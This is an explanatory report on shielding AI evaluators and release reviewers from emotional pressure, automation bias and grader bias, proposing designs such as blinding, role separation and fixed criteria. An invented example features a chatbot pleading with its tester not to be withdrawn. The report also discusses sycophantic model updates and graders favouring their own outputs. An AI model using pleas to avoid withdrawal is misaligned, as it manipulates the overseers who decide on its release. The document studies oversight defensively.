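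Stress might also make testers less inventive. Red-teaming depends on thinking of attacks that nobody has tried, and Pendse and colleagues cite research in which persistent, uncontrollable stress reduced creativity. They leave it to future studies whether looking after red-teamers would help them discover more faults. If stress does make testers less inventive, a stressed team could miss attacks and make a model look safer than it is, even if the team judged every answer correctly.

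The claim that red-teamers soften their reports has the weakest support. A red-teamer who feels ashamed of a successful attack has a motive to play it down, but none of the workers Zhang quotes describes doing so. Anthropic's data only faintly suggest that attackers see their own conversations differently than reviewers do. Attackers rated how successful they had been, and three reviewers then rated a sample of the same conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was 0.49 among the attacker and reviewers together and 0.55 among the reviewers alone. The difference is small, and it could exist because the attackers knew what they had been trying to achieve, not because they felt ashamed.

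Another of Zhang's interviewees liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." If shame does lead red-teamers to soften their reports, a prepared list would give them less reason to do so, but it would also make less use of the imagination that developers hire them for.

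## Oversight designs that do not depend on the evaluator's resistance

Research on automation bias suggests that telling evaluators to be careful would not be enough to protect them from emotional pressure. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found the bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. People followed bad advice from machines and missed problems that the machines hadn't flagged. The review concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent the bias.

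Automation bias differs from emotional manipulation, since a pilot can trust a faulty instrument without feeling anything about it. But a pilot told to double-check the instruments and a tester told to discount a model's charm face a similar difficulty, because both have to remember the instruction when nothing seems wrong.

Doctors make the same mistake with chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the physicians received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM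 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot at all. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it left the doctors vulnerable.

Experience in the job gives partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

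Some of this research may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. Safety testers may therefore resist better than annotators, many of whom are online workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an annotation experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Employers can reduce that effort, though they can't easily change attitudes.

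According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in education or criminal justice, to enable the people who oversee them "to remain aware" of automation bias and to override or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for uses such as policing. This two-person rule can work even if one of them has forgotten about automation bias, whereas the awareness rule depends on the overseer remembering it. Article 14 covers people who oversee a high-risk system in use, so it doesn't protect the verdicts of those who test a chatbot before its release.

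Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that companies may treat the awareness duty as simply a duty to give notice. The duty falls on the company that provides a system, but many causes of automation bias, such as tiredness and workload, lie with the organisation that uses it. They argue that Article 14 should require measures that reduce the bias. For AI evaluators, that would mean arranging the work so that a verdict can be sound even if the person who talked to the model was moved by it.

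### A release review without safeguards

In an invented example, a developer has given a few thousand customers a trial of a new chatbot and must now release it to everyone or withdraw it. One tester has talked to it for three weeks, partly about medicines. In 12 of 400 conversations, or 3%, it recommended a wrong dose.

Near the end, the tester mentions that the company may withdraw the model. The model replies that it is frightened, that she is the only person who has understood it, and that it could improve if she gave it a chance. She knows how the model works and doubts that it feels anything, but she keeps thinking about the reply.

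Nobody has decided in advance how many wrong doses would be too many. In her report, the tester calls the 12 errors unusual cases, quotes the plea in full and recommends release, with a fix to follow. Four managers read the report, including the plea, before they meet the same afternoon to discuss the error rate. They agree that 3% is tolerable for a first version. The minutes record a reasonable argument about the benefits to users, but nobody could tell from them whether the plea had made any difference.

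### Hiding the pressure from the judge

Blinding means withholding information that is irrelevant to a verdict but could sway it. It works before the model's words can influence the judge, who doesn't have to resist a plea they never see. The developer can show the judge only outcomes, such as whether a program ran. In the invented review, a pharmacist could have checked the 400 doses from a list without reading the conversations. If the answer itself needs judging, someone can first rewrite it in neutral language that keeps the content and leaves out the compliments and pleas.

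The most direct evidence comes from language models used as graders, which tend to favour their own answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing two words in an answer with synonyms made graders significantly worse at recognising their own work and less likely to choose their own answer when it was the worse of the two. Looking at worse answers matters because a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. The experiment did not try to hide emotion, however, and it involved no human judges.

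People who compare chatbots often don't know which model wrote each response. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, hides the models' names until a user has voted. This keeps brand loyalty from influencing the vote, but users still see any flattery in the responses.

A neutral rewrite would also leave some flattery in. In Cheng's experiments on advice about personal disputes, taking the user's side mattered much more than friendly wording. An accurate rewrite has to keep the conclusion that the user was right, because that is the substance of the advice. To hide that the advice favors the user, the developer would also have to conceal from the judge which party asked for it.

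Producing the neutral rewrites costs money and creates new risks. A person who writes them is exposed to the emotional pressure that the judge avoids, while a language model may drop a relevant fact without anyone noticing. Comparing a sample of rewrites with the originals would catch some of these errors. Blinding also works badly when tone is part of the product. For example, a judge cannot tell from a neutral summary of a chatbot's replies whether it comforts bereaved people well.

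### Separating the conversation from the decision

In police hostage teams, the negotiator talks to the hostage-taker, but a commander who stays out of the conversation usually decides whether to grant a demand or send in armed officers. Negotiators need to build rapport, and the arrangement allows for the possibility that they may come to sympathise with the hostage-taker.

An AI developer could have one person talk to the model and another decide whether to release it. The tester might still become attached to the model, but that attachment would not directly influence the decision. This design depends on conversations affecting the people who take part in them more strongly, emotionally, than the people who read them later, which is plausible but poorly tested.

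Long conversations with a model may not improve people's judgement. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people answered difficult questions with a language model's help. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were significantly less likely to answer correctly, and a repeat of the study found the same pattern. People may have talked longer about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that the conversations misled them, but it gives no support to the idea that testers get better answers by questioning a model for longer.

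The person who decides on a release will know the model less well than its testers do, and that can be a serious loss. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, some experienced testers correctly felt that something was off. A developer could keep the benefit of such impressions by letting testers demand more tests but not approve a release, and by keeping the model restricted while those tests run. A tester who had become fond of the model could then delay a decision but could not get the model released.

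Separating the tester from the manager who makes the decision fails if the tester's report exposes the manager to the same emotional pressure. The tester chooses which exchanges to quote, and these may include a moving plea. Assigning the roles to different people is also not enough if the decision still depends on users' impressions. When Anthropic's leaders judged Claude Opus 4.6 against a capability threshold, they relied mainly on a survey of staff who had used it.

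### Fixing the criteria and the order of evidence

In 2015 Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed "linear sequential unmasking", a procedure that controls when a forensic examiner learns each fact. A fingerprint examiner first studies only the mark from the crime scene and records its features, then sees the suspect's print. The procedure limits later changes to the original notes and requires a record of each one. Without these rules, the suspect's print might suggest features that the examiner then "finds" in a smudged mark. Facts that have no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession, stay hidden.

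Before anyone talks to the model in a release review, the developer could write down the highest acceptable error rate, the questions it will ask and what it will do if the model fails. The approver would then look at the test results and record a provisional verdict before reading any transcript. If the approver later changed the verdict, the record would show which piece of evidence came just before the change. This procedure can't stop the model's plea from swaying the approver, but it lets colleagues see the effect.

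Studies of people who take advice from AI provide some support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations from the AI were less dependable. They could increase over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the whole task alone.

Recchia's team tested a related idea on 192 people judging a model's answers to difficult questions. Each question had two possible answers, and the model, an older version of GPT-4, was right 75% of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. This didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model had got wrong. In another study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the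 wrong ones. Giving an approver time to look into a model's claims after reading them may therefore strengthen a mistaken first impression.

Criteria set in advance also leave room for bias if they are vague. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that automated graders still favoured their own outputs when they had a fixed list of criteria. A human evaluator has similar room for bias when asked whether an answer is "helpful", and less when asked whether it gives the correct dose. Even a precise threshold can be misread, as it was by some of the staff in Anthropic's survey.

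The main drawback of fixing the tests in advance is rigidity. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so a strict rule to consider only the planned tests would have excluded the most important fault. Reviewers need to be able to add a criterion late, provided they record who added it and what that person had already seen.

### Limits, rotation and delay

If attachment builds up during a conversation, the developer can limit it by capping how long each tester talks to a model. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, a user's conviction that the chatbot cares became about 11 times as strong over 50 turns. If two testers took 25 turns each instead, each tester's conviction would become only 3.4 times as strong.

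Pendse and colleagues describe how journalists who handle violent images compare exposure to radiation, watch for signs that they have had too much and then cut down. They propose that red-teamers do the same. This is meant to protect red-teamers from distress, and nobody has shown that it also makes their judgements more accurate.

Rotating testers can hide faults that appear only in long conversations. Claude Opus 4, for example, became more distressed the longer a user criticised it. To get round this, testers could take turns in one long conversation, so that no one stays for all of it. Each newcomer would have to read the earlier replies, but those would have been adapted to somebody else. Testers who rotate frequently would also lack the familiarity that helped OpenAI's staff notice a change.

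An evaluator's feelings might fade if there were a delay between the last conversation and the verdict. Laux and Ruschemeier mention slower decisions among the measures that people have suggested for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts. How long an evaluator would need to wait is unknown. A day or two would probably protect better against a plea than against a persuasive argument about the model's safety, because pity may well weaken overnight, while a new belief about the model could easily last longer.

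A limit on evaluators' conversations with a model shouldn't also limit the time they have to judge it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, summarises mixed evidence on time pressure, which made people rely more on automation in some experiments and less in others. The practical threat to any delay is the launch date, because a company in a hurry can shorten the delay without any effect that outsiders would notice.

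### Raters who differ in exposure

Adding more raters of the same kind reduces random error but not any bias they share. A developer can learn more by varying how much exposure raters have to the model. For example, some might talk to it while others read only a neutrally worded version of what it wrote.

The earlier scoring model, in which a rater's score is quality plus b times appeal, shows why. Suppose again that each score also contains random noise with a variance of 1. Raters who see the neutral version aren't exposed to the appeal, so for them b is 0. With k raters in each group, the average difference between the groups, and its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to noise alone), are

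expected gap = b × appeal

standard error = √(2/k)

If b is 0.5 and the answer's appeal is 2, the expected gap is one point. With 12 raters in each group, the standard error is about 0.41, so the developer could probably detect the gap. With two in each group, the standard error is one point, and the developer couldn't distinguish the gap from noise. A single panel of 24 exposed raters would give a steadier average but wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

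A gap between the two groups' ratings doesn't prove manipulation, because the raters who saw everything may have noticed a real strength or fault that the neutral version lost. The developer would therefore have to read the answers on which the groups disagreed most. The design also takes more work, because someone has to prepare neutral versions for half the raters.

Diverse membership is a less certain remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier list more diverse teams among common ways to reduce bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams too. Research on automated graders is also mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites one study in which panels of smaller models from different companies could reduce bias, and another of more than 350 models in which the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even across companies. Human raters from very different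 backgrounds can also share a liking for compliments.

### Automated graders

Developers already use automated graders on a large scale. These graders take human feelings out of the verdict, but emotional wording affects them too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven ordinary language models and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The graders compared pairs of answers to maths and science questions. Both answers in a pair were meant to be correct, but one was clearer. To test the effect of emotion, the researchers had another model rewrite one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

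When the clearer answer had the emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, so it chose the worse answer more often than not. The decision models marked the emotional answer down, whereas pity would have led them to favor it. Using such a model as a grader might discourage pleading, but it would also reject a good answer for sounding worried. The ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased than the decision models. Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models, which, like decision models, replace a language model's text output with a number.

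Every grader had instructions to ignore the order of the answers, yet all eight decision models changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places. In most of the bias tests, the verdicts that changed were mainly ones the model had been unsure of, so its probabilities were of some use in spotting these changes. But a grader could still be biased even if it was well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right.

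To measure bias, Lukassen and colleagues separated the effect of a change in wording from ordinary inconsistency:

excess = (share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repeat) − (share that stay the same after the change)

If a grader gives the same verdict 96% of the time when an answer is repeated and 70% of the time when its tone is changed, the change of tone adds 26 percentage points of inconsistency. A developer could use the same calculation for annotators by slipping emotional and neutral versions of the same answers into their normal work some weeks apart. This doesn't rely on annotators knowing whether tone affects them, as asking them would.

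Automated graders have other biases that matter in a release review. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders tended to give higher scores to models from their own family, although Llama and Mistral graders did not. A developer that uses its own model to grade the next one may therefore get a lenient result. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), graders' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Combining several graders doesn't remove a bias they share, so an automated panel could agree with a model that describes itself as careful when people would not.

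Automated systems could also monitor the testers' conversations. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 read 30 invented conversations turn by turn and judged five times at each turn whether the user had formed a one-sided attachment. When all five judgements had to agree, the system flagged all ten conversations that showed attachment and none of the others. When a simple majority was enough, it also flagged six of the ten that were sycophantic but showed no attachment. When one judgement was enough, it also flagged nine of the ten sycophantic conversations and three of the ten ordinary ones.

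A team could use such a monitor to decide when to replace a tester, though it used about ten times as much text processing as a normal chatbot. Claude wrote all the conversations, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would handle real testers, who may hide their attachment or show it in less obvious ways.

### Warnings, supervision and support

Warnings, supervision and support are meant to change how a person handles a feeling, so they depend partly on the evaluator, but they are still worth having alongside the other designs. A short warning takes almost no effort and roughly halved persuasion in experiments with the public. However, Laux and Ruschemeier note that efforts to prevent automation bias may lead people to discount a system's output too heavily, and an evaluator might likewise learn to dismiss every complaint a model makes.

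Supervisors can look for changes that testers don't notice in themselves. Therapists routinely discuss their reactions to clients with a senior colleague, and a tester could do the same after a difficult session. Laux and Ruschemeier also mention keeping a record of decisions, because bias that can't be detected in a single decision might be visible in a long series. A supervisor could check whether a tester's ratings become more lenient after long conversations.

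Another proposed measure is to test people for bias before choosing them for a job. This could help with annotators, but a team of only resistant people might never see how a model treats susceptible people.

Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their proposals from other professions. Actors use "de-roling" routines to leave a character behind and then talk over the experience with others. Similarly, a red-teamer who works from home could use a separate username for testing and close it at the end of the day. Social workers' managers vary the kinds of cases each person handles, and doing the same for testers could spare them from repeating the same grim task every week.

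Support from colleagues looks more promising than a counselling line alone. In a study of content moderators by Spence's group, those who talked to colleagues had lower distress, but those who used mental health services did not. This doesn't show that counselling fails, because more distressed moderators may have been more likely to seek it. Some moderators avoided counselling because they feared that counsellors would report to their employer, and others because they didn't want to upset the counsellor with what they had seen.

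These practices are meant to protect people's health, which is reason enough to adopt them. They would improve verdicts only if they led testers to speak openly about their feelings toward the model. A tester who can tell a colleague "I feel sorry for it" lets the team hand the decision to someone else. Few will admit this if they expect colleagues to think less of them, particularly engineers who pride themselves on knowing that a model is only software.

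### Tried and borrowed designs

Researchers have tested parts of these designs on automated graders or on members of the public who judge AI answers. Nearly all the evidence that these designs would help professional evaluators facing emotional pressure comes from other fields.

| Design | What it interrupts | Main cost | How it can fail | Tried on AI evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Emotional wording on its way to the judge | Preparing neutral versions | The rewrite loses facts or keeps a flattering conclusion | On automated graders, to hide authorship |
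| Separate roles | The tester's feelings on their way to the verdict | The approver knows the model less well | The tester's report carries the pressure | In part, at launch reviews, with no measure of the effect |
| Fixed criteria and order | A feeling that shifts the standard | Less freedom to respond to new faults | Vague criteria leave room for bias | In part, with online participants judging AI answers |
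| Limits, rotation and delay | The build-up of attachment | Slower work and less familiarity | The effect outlasts the delay | No, borrowed |
| Mixed exposure | A shared bias on its way into the average | More raters and more material | Small groups can't reveal the gap | No, though researchers have tried mixed panels of automated graders |
| Automated graders | Human feelings in the verdict | Checking the graders for bias | Emotional tone and self-descriptions sway them | Yes, widely used |
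| Warnings, supervision and support | The step from feeling to judgement | Staff time | People forget, overcorrect or stay silent | Warnings on the public, support practices borrowed |

### The same review with safeguards

In a protected version of the invented review, before the trial starts, the developer sets 400 questions about medicines and writes a rule to withdraw the model if it gets more than 1% of doses wrong. Setting the questions in advance stops a tester who has grown fond of the model from switching to easier ones.

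Three testers share the conversations, and none of them votes on the release. When one of them receives a pleading message from the model, she sends the exchange to a separate team that handles questions about model welfare and manipulation, and tells her supervisor that it upset her. A colleague takes over the conversation the next day.

Meanwhile, a pharmacist who has never seen the chatbot's conversations receives a list of 400 doses and the patients they were for, and marks 12 doses as wrong. Allowing for chance, the true error rate is probably between 1.7% and 5.2%, a range entirely above the limit. The approver sees these figures before anything else and records a provisional decision to withdraw the model.

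Two days later, the approver reads the rest of the evidence, including the welfare team's opinion and a neutral statement that the model asked not to be withdrawn. The approver may still change the decision but has to name the evidence that justifies the change. The plea is not evidence that the doses were right, but it might be a reason to keep a copy of the model after withdrawing it from use, which would not endanger patients.

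The safeguards don't guarantee a good decision. The pharmacist could make mistakes, the 1% limit could be wrong for a product that people use in emergencies, or a chief executive could overrule the approver for commercial reasons. But colleagues could trace any of these errors afterwards, which they couldn't do from the minutes of the unprotected meeting.

### What blinding would hide

Evaluators whose job is to measure manipulation have to see it. Rewriting a manipulative companion app's guilt-laden farewell in neutral language would make the app look harmless. If the pharmacist's list were the only evidence in the hypothetical review, the developer would not learn that its model tells testers that only they understand it. That behavior is itself a fault, and customers would encounter it too.

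Evaluators should assess manipulation separately, with access to the full conversations. They should measure how the model affects people, for instance by comparing the choices of participants who talked to it with those of participants who talked to a neutral version. How much the evaluators like the model shouldn't count towards its quality score.

Welfare is a harder problem because nobody can currently rule out that a model has experiences, even though a plea is weak evidence of suffering. Removing every sign of distress before a developer's leaders saw it would protect their judgement about doses, but it would also make it easier for them never to consider whether the model suffers. Developers have an obvious commercial incentive to avoid that question.

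The welfare reviewers have to see the plea because it is part of what they assess, but they can write down beforehand what would count as evidence, and record an opinion based on other information before they read the most emotional passages. Colleagues who didn't interview the model could also write the conclusion. The approver should have to answer the reviewers' findings in writing. Otherwise, pleas sent through the separate channel could be ignored.

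A more ordinary objection is that no developer could run a procedure like this for every comparison annotators make to train a model. A developer could keep the full procedure for launches and have blinded raters also judge a random sample of everyday comparisons. If their choices differed from the usual annotators' in a consistent direction, the developer could correct the training data before using it to train the reward model.
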